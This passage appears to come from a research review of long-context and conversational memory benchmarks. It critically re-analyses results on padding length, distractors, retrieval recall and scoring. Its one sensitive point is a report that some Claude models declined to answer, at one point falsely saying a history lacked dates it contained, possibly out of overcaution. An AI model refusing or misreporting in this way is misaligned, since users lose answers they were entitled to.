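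The two blank-space columns separate the effect of length from that of distance, much as Kwan and colleagues' two placements of chat did. When the blank space comes before the evidence, the evidence stays next to the question and only the length grows. Llama lost about 20 points on MMLU with either placement, so distance added almost nothing to the loss on that task. On VarSum it lost 20 points from length alone and 48 when the blank space also separated the evidence from the question.

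The commercial models were much steadier. With blank space between evidence and question, GPT-4o stayed at 100% on VarSum and lost 7 points on GSM8K, 1 on MMLU and 3.1 on HumanEval. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. Claude's MMLU score fell by 67.6 points to 14.6%, but random guessing among four options would get 25%, so Claude had probably stopped answering in the required form. Its published VarSum results are identical to its HumanEval results, almost certainly because of a copying error.

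### How a model can recite the evidence and still answer wrongly

In separate runs with essay padding, Du and colleagues asked Llama and Mistral to copy out the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any deviation as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of padding, Llama still copied 97% of the MMLU problems perfectly, the same share as without padding, but its accuracy in answering them dropped from 63% to 39%.

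Recital was not always perfect. Mistral's fell by 29 points on MMLU at 30,000 tokens, close to the limit of its 32,000-token window. The gap between accuracy and recital is clearer in the shorter texts. With 7,500 tokens, Llama's accuracy on VarSum fell by 59 points, while its recital fell by 8. Du and colleagues did not test recital with blank space or with any commercial model, so "perfect retrieval" applies only to two small models with one kind of padding.

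Copying a passage is easier than using the information in it. The instruction to recite identifies where to begin, and each copied word helps the model predict the next. To add three variables out of 50, the model has to pick out the right three, keep them apart from the rest and do the sum. The MMLU prompt requires the option number immediately, so the model can't write out the evidence first. A model may be able to find a passage on request yet not use it properly for another task.

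Du and colleagues' remedy supports this reading. They had Mistral recite the evidence, then put the recited text into a new, short prompt with the question. On GSM8K problems with 26,250 tokens of essays added, accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. The model could evidently retrieve enough to solve about half of the problems it had been getting wrong.

Models that reason at length before answering may also reason less and make more mistakes when irrelevant text precedes a problem. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put either a long stretch of Shakespeare or an unrelated problem before olympiad mathematics problems. The final message contained the whole problem, so the models didn't have to retrieve anything from earlier text. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8% with Shakespeare and 67.0% with the unrelated problem, and its average reasoning shrank from about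 28,800 tokens to 16,400 and 17,400, respectively. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by only 2.5 and 0.3 points, respectively.

Most of the reasoning that disappeared was checking. With Shakespeare in the context, Qwen3-32B, an older model, reached its first candidate answer 12% sooner and wrote 36% less reasoning after that point. Rodionov and colleagues then cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and let the model continue. It stopped reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with no padding and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of padding. Less checking can't explain Llama's losses on MMLU, where the model wrote no reasoning, but it could explain why a current model makes more mistakes after a few unrelated turns without having forgotten anything.

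### Blank space and masking as controls for length

Blank space looks like the purest form of length, but models rarely meet thousands of blanks in a row. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, compared it with dull but ordinary padding, namely random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. On MMLU with 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored as follows:

| Padding | None | Neutral text | Masked text | Blank space |
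|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.1% | 57.5% | 53.9% | 36.0% |

The neutral text lowered the score by 1.6 points, and the blank space lowered it by 23.1. If length were the cause, the two drops should have been similar. At 2,048 tokens, the blank space caused no comparable drop.

Liu's main task was simpler recall, in which the text contains a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and the model has to complete the same sentence at the end. With neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy stayed between 96% and 100% from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. With the same text masked, it fell to about 50% at 32,000. Masking leaves a jump in the position numbers that never occurs in training, and Liu argues that this jump causes the drop. Du and colleagues' own results for Llama fit this explanation. Llama lost more on HumanEval and GSM8K with masked padding than with visible blanks, whereas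 masking should have helped if the problem were having to read the padding.

This weakens but does not refute the claim that length alone hurts performance. Liu has no MMLU results for neutral text beyond about 4,000 tokens, and most of Du and colleagues' losses occurred at those longer lengths. The recall task needs only one fact, and its final sentence repeats the wording of the evidence.

Other controls gave mixed results. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) more than doubled the length of its inputs with noise while keeping the number of items constant, and success rates stayed broadly similar. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) tested four kinds of padding, up to about 5,000 tokens. Some models were sensitive to the padding's content, especially English prose, but length was not a universal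 bottleneck.

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) shows that the effect of length can be overestimated when another factor varies with it. In the paper's initial data, deeper proofs came with longer texts, and a regression attributed nearly all the errors to length, with a coefficient of −1.48 against −0.15 for proof depth. When each text length was paired with questions of every depth, the coefficients were −0.54 for length and −0.36 for depth, both significant.

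Length alone probably explains little of the loss in a short scripted test. Twelve turns about football might come to a few hundred tokens, while the smallest blank padding Du and colleagues used was 3,750 tokens, which lowered Llama's scores by between 0.4 and 11.5 points. Length could explain much more of the loss when a small model is given a history of 100,000 tokens in full.

### Distance at a fixed length

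*BioMem* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) varies the distance between the evidence and the question by reordering the sessions in long conversations about health. Each conversation has three layouts, all with the same sessions and total length. In the near layout, the irrelevant sessions come before the evidence. In the far layout, they come between the evidence and the question. In the medium layout, about half come before the evidence and the rest come after it.

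The experiment tested two memory systems: A-MEM, which stores linked notes and revises them as new information arrives, and LightMem, which filters the conversation and consolidates it later. A-MEM scored above 81% at distances up to 26,000 tokens and 76.7% in the farthest group, which reached 42,000. Its success at retrieving the evidence declined similarly. LightMem showed no consistent trend across distances, although a regression found a modest negative association with distance for both systems.

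The decline for A-MEM is small enough to be noise. *BioMem* gives no counts for its five distance groups, but it mentions 600 observations, which would fit 100 questions in six conditions (three distance layouts and three lengths). If so, the 300 distance observations would average 60 per group, and a difference of five points would be about three answers. The groups also contain different questions, because a fact can be 42,000 tokens from the question only if its history has that much irrelevant text to move. Comparing the same questions in the near and far layouts would avoid this problem.

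Distance also means something different for a memory system than for a model that reads the whole conversation, because a fact retrieved from 42,000 tokens back may be placed right beside the question. Distance can still matter indirectly, for instance if A-MEM repeatedly revises an old note as later sessions come in. In *BioMem*, whether the system retrieved all the evidence mattered far more than how far back the evidence was. Distance therefore explains at most a few points of a memory system's loss.

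The length test in the same paper removed irrelevant sessions from before the evidence, leaving the distance unchanged. On 100 questions, with median histories of 23,000, 36,000 and 48,000 tokens, A-MEM scored 78.3%, 81.7% and 83.0%, and LightMem scored 74.0%, 74.7% and 73.0%. But when *BioMem* sorted 325 questions by the natural length of their histories, A-MEM's score fell from about 95% with the shortest to 74% with the longest. Longer natural histories probably contain more updates and harder questions, which a tester with only the second set of figures could mistake for an effect of length.

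### Where the experiments disagree

| Experiment | What changed | What stayed fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues | Number of messages containing the request, with a reply after each | The information | 39% lower when split; about 5% lower when concatenated |
| *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* | Content of earlier replies | User messages, number of turns | +0.027 on average; −0.133 to +0.223 by task |
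| Tian and colleagues | Spacing of ten items | Length | Performance varied by 20 to 30% |
| Du and colleagues, blank space before evidence | Length | Distance | −7 to −20 points at 30,000 tokens |
| Liu, neutral text | Length, and distance with it | Fact and question | Almost no loss of recall up to 32,000 tokens |
| *BioMem*, sessions removed | Length | Evidence, distance | No consistent fall from 23,000 to 48,000 tokens |
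| *BioMem*, sessions moved | Distance | Sessions, length | A-MEM slightly lower at the farthest; no consistent trend for LightMem |

The findings conflict most sharply on the effect of length. Part of the conflict comes from the task, since Liu's models had to repeat a number and Du and colleagues' models had to use the evidence. The padding matters at least as much, because blank space hurt MMLU scores far more than neutral text of the same length. The model matters too, since blank space that took 48 points off Llama's VarSum score barely affected GPT-4o. *BioMem*'s flat results don't contradict Du and colleagues' findings, because a memory system passes on only a selection of a longer history.

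Ordinary text can still harm reasoning in newer models. All five models that Rodionov and colleagues tested lost accuracy, by 2.5 to 9.8 points, when Shakespeare was placed before the olympiad problems. These losses are much smaller than Llama's worst, and the problems were hard enough for extra checking to help.

The range of lengths probably doesn't explain why the results on distance differ. Llama's extra 28 points of loss on VarSum appeared at 30,000 tokens, well within the range where *BioMem* found only small changes. A more plausible explanation is that Llama had to find the distant facts itself, while A-MEM and LightMem used a search. Spacing also had a considerable effect on Tian and colleagues' models, which read everything too, but their material was not conversation. None of the experiments in the table moved facts further away in a chat that a current model read in full.

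## The number and similarity of distractors varied

Tavakoli and colleagues suspected that unrelated sessions are too easy to tell apart from the evidence. A similar distractor, such as a message about Ana's sister's shellfish allergy, could lead a model to the wrong menu much more easily than chitchat about football.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, compared the two kinds of distractor directly. They gave seven models the same questions with nothing added, with a random chat from a collection of real conversations, or with a passage that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Two of their question sets, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue, need facts from several documents. These are the scores of five of the models:

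| Model | MultihopRAG: nothing / chat / similar | MuSiQue: nothing / chat / similar |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 / 82.8 / 33.0 | 87.3 / 84.9 / 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.0 / 71.0 / 31.0 | 82.0 / 69.4 / 45.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.0 / 62.3 / 28.0 | 75.0 / 63.5 / 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 70.0 / 65.3 / 63.3 | 80.0 / 72.3 / 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0 / 71.3 / 72.4 | 85.0 / 69.4 / 64.3 |

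Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by one or two points with the chitchat and by more than half with the similar passage. For gpt-oss-120b, the two distractors lowered the score by about the same amount. Chitchat therefore looks like the easier distractor for fact retrieval, but how much easier depends heavily on the model.

Chitchat can also lower scores, though. On graduate-level science questions that can be answered without the added text, a random chat lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.4 to 72.0, nearly as much as a similar passage did (69.8). On multiple-choice questions that test for a survival instinct, the chat lowered the model's score from 84.4 to 53.7, while the similar passage lowered it only to 82.5.

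### Distractors that share the evidence's vocabulary

In *UTILMEM*, Qing, Shi and Vosoughi (2026) varied both the number and the similarity of the distractors. Their benchmark, released in August 2026, has 1,717 questions that call for long answers drawn from several chat sessions. For example, one user wants a single study guide covering five AI assignments, and another wants a financial plan for leaving the military. Qing and colleagues kept a question only if two judge models agreed that the answers got worse as evidence sessions were removed.

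They made the similar distractors in two steps:

1. A language model reads an evidence session and proposes a conversation on a different subject that reuses five to ten of its words or phrases.
2. The model writes that conversation at about the same length as the evidence session. It must use enough specialist vocabulary for a person to recognise the new subject immediately, and it must not copy or contradict the evidence.

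A question about how a user's body coped with longer training runs has a distractor in which an engineer discusses a rover that completed a 2.5-hour "run" with voltage problems. Another distractor, for a user who freezes during therapy, is about a rescue dog that freezes at the vet's.

Both are fairly mild for similar distractors, since a person would dismiss them immediately. *MemConflict* (Tao et al., 2026) uses probably harder distractors, which are facts that are true of someone else in the user's life, like the sister's allergy. A model can't dismiss such a fact by its topic and has to remember whom it concerns.

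### How the score works

To see what distractors do when no evidence is missing, Qing and colleagues first had a model answer each question from the evidence sessions alone. This answer became the reference. The model then answered again with all the evidence sessions still in its input, but with distractor sessions shuffled in among them. Two judges, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, compared the new answer with the reference and rated it from 1 to 10, where 10 means as good as the reference. If $S$ is the average rating, the published score is

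$$\frac{S-1}{9}\times 100.$$

This scale can make answers look worse than they are. The judges' instructions describe a 6 as a mostly useful answer with one clear, limited problem, but a 6 becomes 55.6 on this scale, which sounds close to failure.

Qing and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models. The table's scores for 10 unrelated sessions are calculated from the gaps they published. For 40 unrelated sessions, they gave only an approximate range covering all three models.

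| Model | 10 similar | 10 unrelated | Gap | 40 similar | 40 unrelated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 48.2 | 66.8 | 18.6 | 47.4 | 57–60 | about 10–13 |
| Qwen3-235B | 59.2 | 69.6 | 10.4 | 56.0 | 57–60 | about 1–4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 63.1 | 71.3 | 8.2 | 57.2 | 57–60 | about 0–3 |

With 10 distractors, similarity clearly matters, and it matters most for the smallest model.

### The gap narrows as distractors accumulate

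In Qing and colleagues' figures, the gap between similar and unrelated distractors nearly disappears for the two larger models when there are 40 distractors, and shrinks by about a third or more for Qwen3-30B. This contradicts their claim that the gap "remains large" whatever the number of distractors.

They also conclude that distractors beyond the tenth do little further damage, but this holds only for similar distractors. Going from 10 to 40 of those lowered scores by between 0.8 and 5.9 points, while the same increase in unrelated sessions lowered them by roughly 7 to 14 points. A test with only 10 sessions of chitchat would therefore make chitchat look relatively harmless, while a test with 40 might make it look almost as harmful as text designed to confuse.

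Length may explain part of this. The benchmark's full histories average about 120,000 tokens over 60 to 70 sessions, or a little under 2,000 tokens per session, so 40 extra sessions add roughly 70,000 tokens. The amount of text may matter more than its subject when so much is added.

Similar and unrelated distractors may also differ in length, as they did in *MT-OSC*. The unrelated sessions come from the benchmark's other four fields, one of which is discussions of company filings. These discussions run much longer than the rest, so for most questions the unrelated sessions could have been longer than the similar ones, and the extra length would make them look more harmful.

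### Do the first few distractors do most of the damage?

According to Qing and colleagues, it takes only 1.5 similar distractors to cost Qwen3-30B a quarter of its score, 1.7 for Qwen3-235B and 2.2 for Qwen3-Max. (The fractions presumably come from drawing a line between the numbers they tested.) Combining these with the other scores gives the points lost for each added similar distractor:

| Model | While the score falls from 100 to 75 | From there to 10 distractors | From 10 to 40 distractors |
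|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.7 | 3.2 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.7 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 11.4 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

The first column depends on a starting score of 100 at zero distractors. For that point, a judge model lightly reworded the reference answer, keeping all its facts, instead of a model answering the question. Qing and colleagues chose this method because a model at its most predictable setting would reproduce nearly the same answer from the same input.

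All the other points on the curve use newly written answers. Adding the first distractor therefore both puts irrelevant text into the input and makes the model write a different answer. That answer can get a lower rating even if the distractor did not mislead the model, because there are many sensible ways to organise a financial plan, and a good one may leave out something in the reference.

The judges' instructions may increase the measured loss, because they identify which answer the model wrote with distractors present and require the lower rating when an answer falls between two levels. In a check on 1,717 answers from a search-based system, the two judges' ratings were within one point of each other for 83% of answers. But both judges worked from the same instructions, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias.

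A better control would use fresh answers generated without distractors. The tester could shuffle the evidence sessions or reword the question, have the model answer again, and have the judge rate the new answer as usual without knowing which condition it came from. If these answers averaged 8 out of 10, the curve would start at 78, and nearly all of the first 25 points of loss would come from the scoring. If they averaged 9.8, Qing and colleagues' interpretation would hold.

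The problem affects the start of the curve much more than it affects the comparison between similar and unrelated distractors, because both of those conditions use fresh answers.

### Distractors chosen by a search engine

Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Haystack Engineering*, used a proper zero-distractor condition, in which the model answers from the evidence alone. Their benchmark, HaystackCraft, has 500 questions about Wikipedia, some of which need up to four articles. The software puts the needed articles into the input, then fills the remaining space with the other articles that a search engine ranks highest for the question. One search engine matches words and another compares meanings. Averaging the published scores of the 12 models gives the following (the score, F1, measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one):

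| Distractors chosen by | None | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 67.7 | 66.6 | 60.5 | 52.6 |
| Comparing meanings | 67.7 | 64.8 | 58.8 | 50.1 |

HaystackCraft adds the articles most similar to the question first, yet these lowered scores by only one to three points. Most of the loss came later, as less similar articles were added. The pattern in *UTILMEM* is the reverse, which makes its steep first drop look more suspicious. The comparison isn't conclusive, because HaystackCraft requires short answers and only a few whole articles fit into 8,000 tokens.

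At 128,000 tokens, all 12 models scored lower with distractors chosen by meaning, though by an average of only 2.5 points. Shuffling the articles instead of keeping them in the search engine's ranking order lowered average scores more, by about five points. Li and colleagues compared two kinds of similar distractor but didn't test unrelated articles, so their results can't show how much easier chitchat would have been.

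Scores fell less for stronger models. On 100 of the questions, GPT-5 scored 78.3 without distractors and 75.2 at 128,000 tokens when the articles were chosen by matching words and then re-ranked by the links between them.

Adding distractors doesn't always lower a score steadily. *VoiceLongMemEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests memory for how a user sounded, used three, five and ten distractor sessions. Two models scored higher with five sessions than with three, then declined at ten, while a third declined throughout. Each result comes from a single run, so the rises may be noise.

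### One misleading sentence

A similar distractor can do harm without making the text noticeably longer. In 2025, Hong, Troynikov and Huber, in *Context Rot*, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. (All three are from Chroma, a company that sells retrieval software and so has an interest in showing that models handle long inputs badly.) In one experiment, the model had to find the best writing advice that the narrator got from a college classmate, which was to write every week. The long text around it could also contain up to four distractors, each a single sentence:

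- the best advice from a college professor
- the worst advice from the college classmate
- the best advice from a classmate in high school
- advice from the college classmate that the narrator once thought was the best, "but not anymore"

In Hong and colleagues' tests, one distractor lowered performance, and four lowered it further. The effect grew as the surrounding text got longer. A one-sentence distractor adds almost nothing to a text of many thousands of tokens, so the extra length can't explain the drop. The tests are therefore cleaner evidence about similarity than a comparison of whole sessions, although they used only one fact and four distractors for each of two subjects.

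Some distractors also did more harm than others. In one combination of facts and background text, the second and third distractors in the list seem to have appeared most often in wrong answers. A test with only one similar distractor may therefore mainly measure how misleading that particular sentence is.

Models with similar accuracy scores can fail in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer, whereas the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. In the dinner example, a model that asks about allergies again is annoying, but one that confidently suggests the sister's menu for Ana could make her ill.

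Similarity between the evidence and the background as a whole had mixed effects. When the background consisted of essays, models found facts about information retrieval more easily than facts about writing, which were more like the essays. When it consisted of research papers, models found both kinds of fact about equally well.

### Poor answers with the evidence in hand

When distractors are similar, finding the evidence may not be enough to produce a good answer. Qing and colleagues ran a simple search over the full histories and picked out the cases in which it returned at least 80% of the evidence sessions. Many of the answers in these cases were still poor. Average ratings ranged from 6.4 out of 10 for questions about mental wellness to 7.9 for personal finance, and 53% of the mental wellness answers scored 6 or less.

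A search with 80% recall can still miss one evidence session in five. But if a question has four or fewer evidence sessions, recall of at least 80% means the search found them all, because three out of four is only 75%. At least half of the mental wellness questions fall into this group, so missing sessions probably don't explain all the poor answers there. The scoring may explain some of them, since these ratings use the same reference answers.

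Similar distractors can also mislead the search. One user asked for a summary of AI coursework that included a dataset on kidney disease and a regression exercise about slime. Mem0, which stores only short facts, returned notes about a short story called *Equation of a Slime*, and the model described the story's hero, a biochemist with kidney disease. Overall, Mem0 scored 17.3 out of 100, compared with about 59 for a search of the original messages. The selection of questions puts Mem0 at a disadvantage because it favours those whose answers get worse when details are missing.

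Hong and colleagues also tested models on 306 questions from *LongMemEval*, giving them either the full history or only the relevant passages. The relevant passages were about 300 tokens on average, and the full history about 113,000. Every model did better with only the relevant passages. Letting models reason before answering raised both scores but did not close the gap.

The gap was widest for the Claude models, mostly because they declined to answer. When asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates, although it did. The model could have given this reply either because it failed to find the dates or because it was too cautious to use them.

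The focused version cuts more than Wu and colleagues' evidence-only condition. It also removes the irrelevant parts of the evidence sessions and nearly all the distance between the facts, so the gap includes more than the harm from unrelated sessions.

### A recent message that looks like the answer

The similar distractors described so far could appear anywhere in the text. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese dialogues, puts one close to the question. Of its 209 tasks, 35 end with a very short question that refers to something much earlier.

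In one conversation, a user is preparing equipment for handover. The first message defines a unit that "needs it" as one whose paperwork someone must cross-check. Later the user adds a vacuum pump to the handover list. Seven user messages after that, the user adds an old fixture to a separate log, and the conversation turns to temporary labels. The last message is, "Does the unit that was added later need it too?"

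The user appears to mean the pump and its paperwork, but a model that follows the recent messages will answer about the fixture and its label. A person might well ask which unit the user meant, so some failures on such tasks may come from an unclear question.

Of the 22 model configurations that Ye and colleagues tested between May and July 2026, Grok 4.5 scored highest on these tasks, at 78.0%. GPT-5.5 scored 69.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 49.9% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 20.8%. An answer about the wrong thing scores zero, whatever else it contains. All five models tested both with and without extended reasoning scored 3.6 to 12.5 points higher with it.

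Ye and colleagues describe the target as more than 20 turns back. These dialogues have only 18 to 21 user messages, so in most of them the target can be that far back only if replies also count as turns. In the equipment example, the pump is added to the list ten user messages before the question.

The scores also don't measure how much the recent competitor hurts performance, because the tasks have no version without it. Replacing the messages about the fixture and the labels with equally long ones about the weather would provide that comparison. The scores don't estimate ordinary performance either, because Ye and colleagues chose the 35 tasks from 700 candidates partly for their difficulty and rejected those with weak distractors.

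Another 34 tasks in the benchmark suggest that unrelated chitchat can be enough to make a model miss a fact when the question gives no hint of it. In one, the user complains about cat hair in the second message, then spends some forty messages on skincare, television and yoga. The user finally asks for flowers for the home and mentions lilies, which are poisonous to cats. GPT-5.5 scored highest on these tasks, at 71.2%, while Grok 4.5 scored 48.9%. Forgetting didn't cause every failure, however. On a task about pet safety, Grok accounted for the cat and the danger of lilies but recommended other flowers that are also poisonous to cats.

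In a single-run test of 17 models on these tasks, the average score was 41.2% when the history contained no replies, 44.3% when it contained each model's own replies, and 53.4% when it contained GPT-5.5's replies instead. Ye and colleagues attribute the improvement to replies that turned passing remarks into explicit requirements. For example, the remark about cat hair became a requirement that the plants be safe for pets.

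## Tracing the stage at which a fact was lost

A memory system can lose a fact at several stages, and each needs a different fix. Better search can't find a fact the system never stored, and more storage won't help if the model received the fact but didn't use it. The table follows the message "Ana cannot eat nuts" through a typical system.

| Stage | How the dinner question could fail there | When the model reads the whole history itself |
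|---|---|---|
| Stored | The system rewrites the message as "Ana is a fussy eater" | No such stage |
| Found | A search for "menu for Friday" misses the entry about nuts | The model has to find the fact in its own context |
| Kept after ranking | The search finds 60 entries, and the one about nuts isn't among the ten that the system keeps | No such stage |
| Passed to the model | The prompt has room for only nine of the ten, and the software drops the one about nuts | The application may drop or summarise old messages |
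| Combined | The model has all three facts and suggests an almond cake | Same |
| Scored | The menu is fine, but the judge rejects it because the reference answer lists other dishes | Same |

With a memory system, a tester can inspect the output that each stage passes to the next. A model that reads the whole history finds and combines facts in one process, so the tester sees only the final output. Asking the model to recite the evidence gives some indication of where a fact was lost, but Du and colleagues found that a model can recite a passage and still fail to use it.

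*MemFail* (2026) gives an example of a fact that a system stored but didn't return. Amara sends her childhood teacher a postcard only when she is in her hometown. When the system was asked whether she would send one from a distant resort, it returned a note that she writes "during certain visits to places". The model answered "maybe", which was reasonable given that note but wrong.

*EvalMem* separately checks whether the store contains the needed fact, whether the system's search returns it, and whether the model can answer when given clean evidence. Across seven memory systems on LoCoMo, search problems contributed to wrong answers on 22.1% of all questions, storage problems on 7.7% and answering problems on 6.5%. One wrong answer can count in more than one category. Search problems also include facts returned too far down the list or among too much irrelevant text. *EvalMem* doesn't count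 an answering problem when distractors mislead a model that can answer from clean evidence.

The evaluator has to search the store to check whether a fact is there, and this search can miss facts. An ordinary search missed 29.8% of the stored facts, so the evaluator would have mistaken some of the system's search failures for storage failures. A more thorough search, which also used the text of the evidence, missed 4.4%.

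### Evidence recall and complete evidence recall

To follow facts through a system, a tester needs labels that identify the turns supporting each answer. Let $G$ be the set of labelled turns for a question and $S$ the set of turns that remain after some stage. Then

$$\text{evidence recall} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{complete evidence recall} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } G \subseteq S,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

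If a question needs four turns and the system returns three of them, evidence recall is 75% and complete evidence recall is zero. Complete evidence recall usually matters more, because three of the four facts may be no more useful than none.

*Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks how many days a camera's remote shutter release took to arrive. The user had ordered it on 5 February and received it on 10 February. The search returned the message about the order and other messages about photography but missed the one about the arrival, so evidence recall was 50%. The model replied with something about selling an old tripod.

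Average evidence recall can mislead because some studies pool the turns from all questions, while others calculate recall for each question and then average. *Chain on Demand* (Lu, Li and Xue, 2026) reports both for 100 LoCoMo questions. Its system selected 84 of the 142 labelled items, or 59%, but its average recall per question was 85%. The misses must have been concentrated in a few questions with many labelled items, and these questions matter most when testing retrieval of scattered facts.

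### Where labelled turns drop out of a search

In *Where Did the Evidence Go?*, Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko (2026) followed labelled turns through a whole search process. They used REALTALK, which contains ten conversations that real people held by message over 21 days, and focused on 108 questions that need facts from different places. These questions have 327 labelled turns, half of them at least 380 turns before the end of the conversation.

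Their system, EviCover, breaks each question into up to four requirements and searches for each one. A small model scores every turn found, and the system keeps the best 120. A larger model then helps choose the ten turns that the answering model will see.

| Stage | Labelled turns remaining, of 327 | Questions with all their turns, of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the searches | 217 | 63 |
| Among the best 120 | 207 | 60 |
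| In the final ten | 124 | 38 |

The searches missed 110 turns, the scoring step lost only ten, and the final choice discarded another 83. An ideal choice from the same candidates would have kept all 60 complete sets, so the ten-turn limit did not cause the losses in the final step. Taking the ten highest-scoring turns kept 36 complete sets, only two fewer than the larger model kept. Scoring turns one at a time can fill the list with several messages about Ana's visit and leave no room for the one about her allergy.

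Some of the turns may have been nearly impossible to find. Thirty-three were pictures or other media with no text in the published data, and 63% of the rest shared no content word with the question.

The judge rated 34 of the 38 answers based on complete evidence as correct or partly correct (89.5%), compared with 50 of the other 70 (71.4%). But 35 of these 84 successes were refusals that the judge accepted, and nobody checked whether the conversations lacked the answer. If many of the refusals came from questions with incomplete evidence, the true gap is wider than 18 points.

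EviCover passed ten more labelled turns to the answering model than a simpler search did, and supplied all the evidence for two more questions. Fully correct answers still fell from 35 to 32, a difference that could easily be noise. Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko then kept the same ten turns for each question and changed only the answering model's instructions. Correct answers rose from 32 to 36, but accepted refusals fell from 35 to 24, so the overall acceptance rate dropped from 62.0% to 55.6%.

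Li and colleagues' system in *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* recovered much more evidence by continuing to search. It starts with ten turns and repeats the search with the same question, each time leaving out the turns it already has. These are the results on 200 LoCoMo questions:

| Turns passed to the model | Complete evidence recall | Answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.5% | 53.5% |
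| 18, after one more search | 57.0% | 67.5% |
| 34, after three more searches | 63.0% | 70.0% |

Much of the missing evidence was evidently in the store, ranked just below the cut-off. On LongMemEval's smaller history, further searches raised accuracy from 70.4% to 82.2%. But the extra turns include surrounding context as well as labelled evidence, so the gains don't measure the value of the evidence alone. Neither study measured how much accuracy improves when the model is given the complete evidence for every question.

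### Does missing evidence cause the wrong answers?

The clearest association between complete evidence and good answers comes from *BioMem*, whose distance experiment moved irrelevant sessions around. Across 600 observations, the memory system A-MEM retrieved all the required evidence in 82% of cases. Its average answer score was 89.7 in those cases and 43.2 in the rest. Together these give

$$0.82 \times 89.7 + 0.18 \times 43.2 \approx 81.3,$$

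which matches the overall scores of about 80 in the same experiments.

Complete evidence would probably not have raised the average all the way to 89.7, because the questions with missing evidence are probably harder than the others. When a question needs five facts, the search has more chances to miss one and the model has more to combine. The model would have answered some of these questions wrong even with all the evidence. The 600 observations probably cover only about 100 questions, so one hard question may appear six times in the low-scoring group.

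Missing evidence would explain only about half of the points lost, even if it caused every loss in the incomplete cases. The average is 18.7 points below 100. The incomplete cases account for $0.18 \times 56.8 \approx 10.2$ of those points, and cases with all the evidence account for the other 8.4.

The results for LightMem also suggest that the two groups contain different questions. It retrieved complete evidence in only 41% of cases, and its score fell from 81.8 to 66.2 when something was missing, a gap of 16 points compared with A-MEM's 47. LightMem missed evidence so often that its incomplete group probably includes many easy questions, while A-MEM's contains mainly hard ones. LightMem may also have kept the needed information in a summary that didn't count as the labelled evidence.

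In a separate test on 325 questions, *BioMem* improved A-MEM's search, and 26 wrong answers became right. Recall of the labelled evidence had increased for only 11 of them. Ten other answers went from right to wrong, eight of them with unchanged recall. The changes that recall doesn't explain may come from the order of the retrieved messages or from variation between runs.

### The same fact at eight points in a growing history

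Asking about the same fact repeatedly removes some of the differences between questions. *MemTrace*, released in June 2026, tracks 835 facts and distractor items about 20 users across eight checkpoints as the users' histories grow. It tests 13 systems, including models that read the whole history. The table gives average accuracy at the first two and last two checkpoints.

| System | How it gets its facts | Early | Late | Change |
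|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Reads the whole history | 61.3% | 27.9% | −33.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | Reads the whole history | 56.2% | 27.7% | −28.5 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | Searches a graph of linked facts | 56.8% | 36.5% | −20.2 |
| BM25 | Searches for matching words | 45.2% | 32.0% | −13.2 |
| Mem0 | Searches short stored facts | 32.4% | 23.1% | −9.3 |

Mem0 lost the least, but it also started with the least. The two models that read the whole history lost the most, although they had no separate store or search that could have dropped a fact. Unless software shortened the history, they must have failed to find or combine the facts. The checkpoints don't cover exactly the same facts, because the early ones can include only those the user had already mentioned.

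*MemTrace* then tried to separate failures to find the evidence from failures to use it. For each of 300 questions, it ran a simple search by meaning for the session containing the evidence. The search missed the session for 21 questions. It found the session for another 220, but the tested system had answered those questions wrongly. The system had answered the remaining 59 correctly. *MemTrace* concludes that the main problem is using evidence, since failures to use it were ten times as common as failed searches.

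That conclusion is too strong, because the result shows only that the facts could be found, not that each system found them. The simple search was separate from most of the systems tested, and it only had to find the right session. Mem0 had answered wrongly on 234 of the 279 questions where the search succeeded. It could have discarded the fact before storing it or failed to find it later, and *MemTrace* would still classify the error as a failure to use evidence.

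Supplying the evidence directly is more informative. *MemTrace* gave GPT-4o-mini the needed evidence for 120 hard questions, and accuracy rose to between 80% and 85%, whereas the original systems had averaged between 0% and 34%, depending on the group of questions. When the session was findable but the answer was wrong, the same treatment produced correct answers 80% to 84% of the time, whichever system had failed. Some of this gain would have appeared on any second attempt, because the test included only wrong answers. Still, most of the questions were clearly answerable. The failures that remained, about a fifth, point to problems with combining the facts, or with the labels and scoring.

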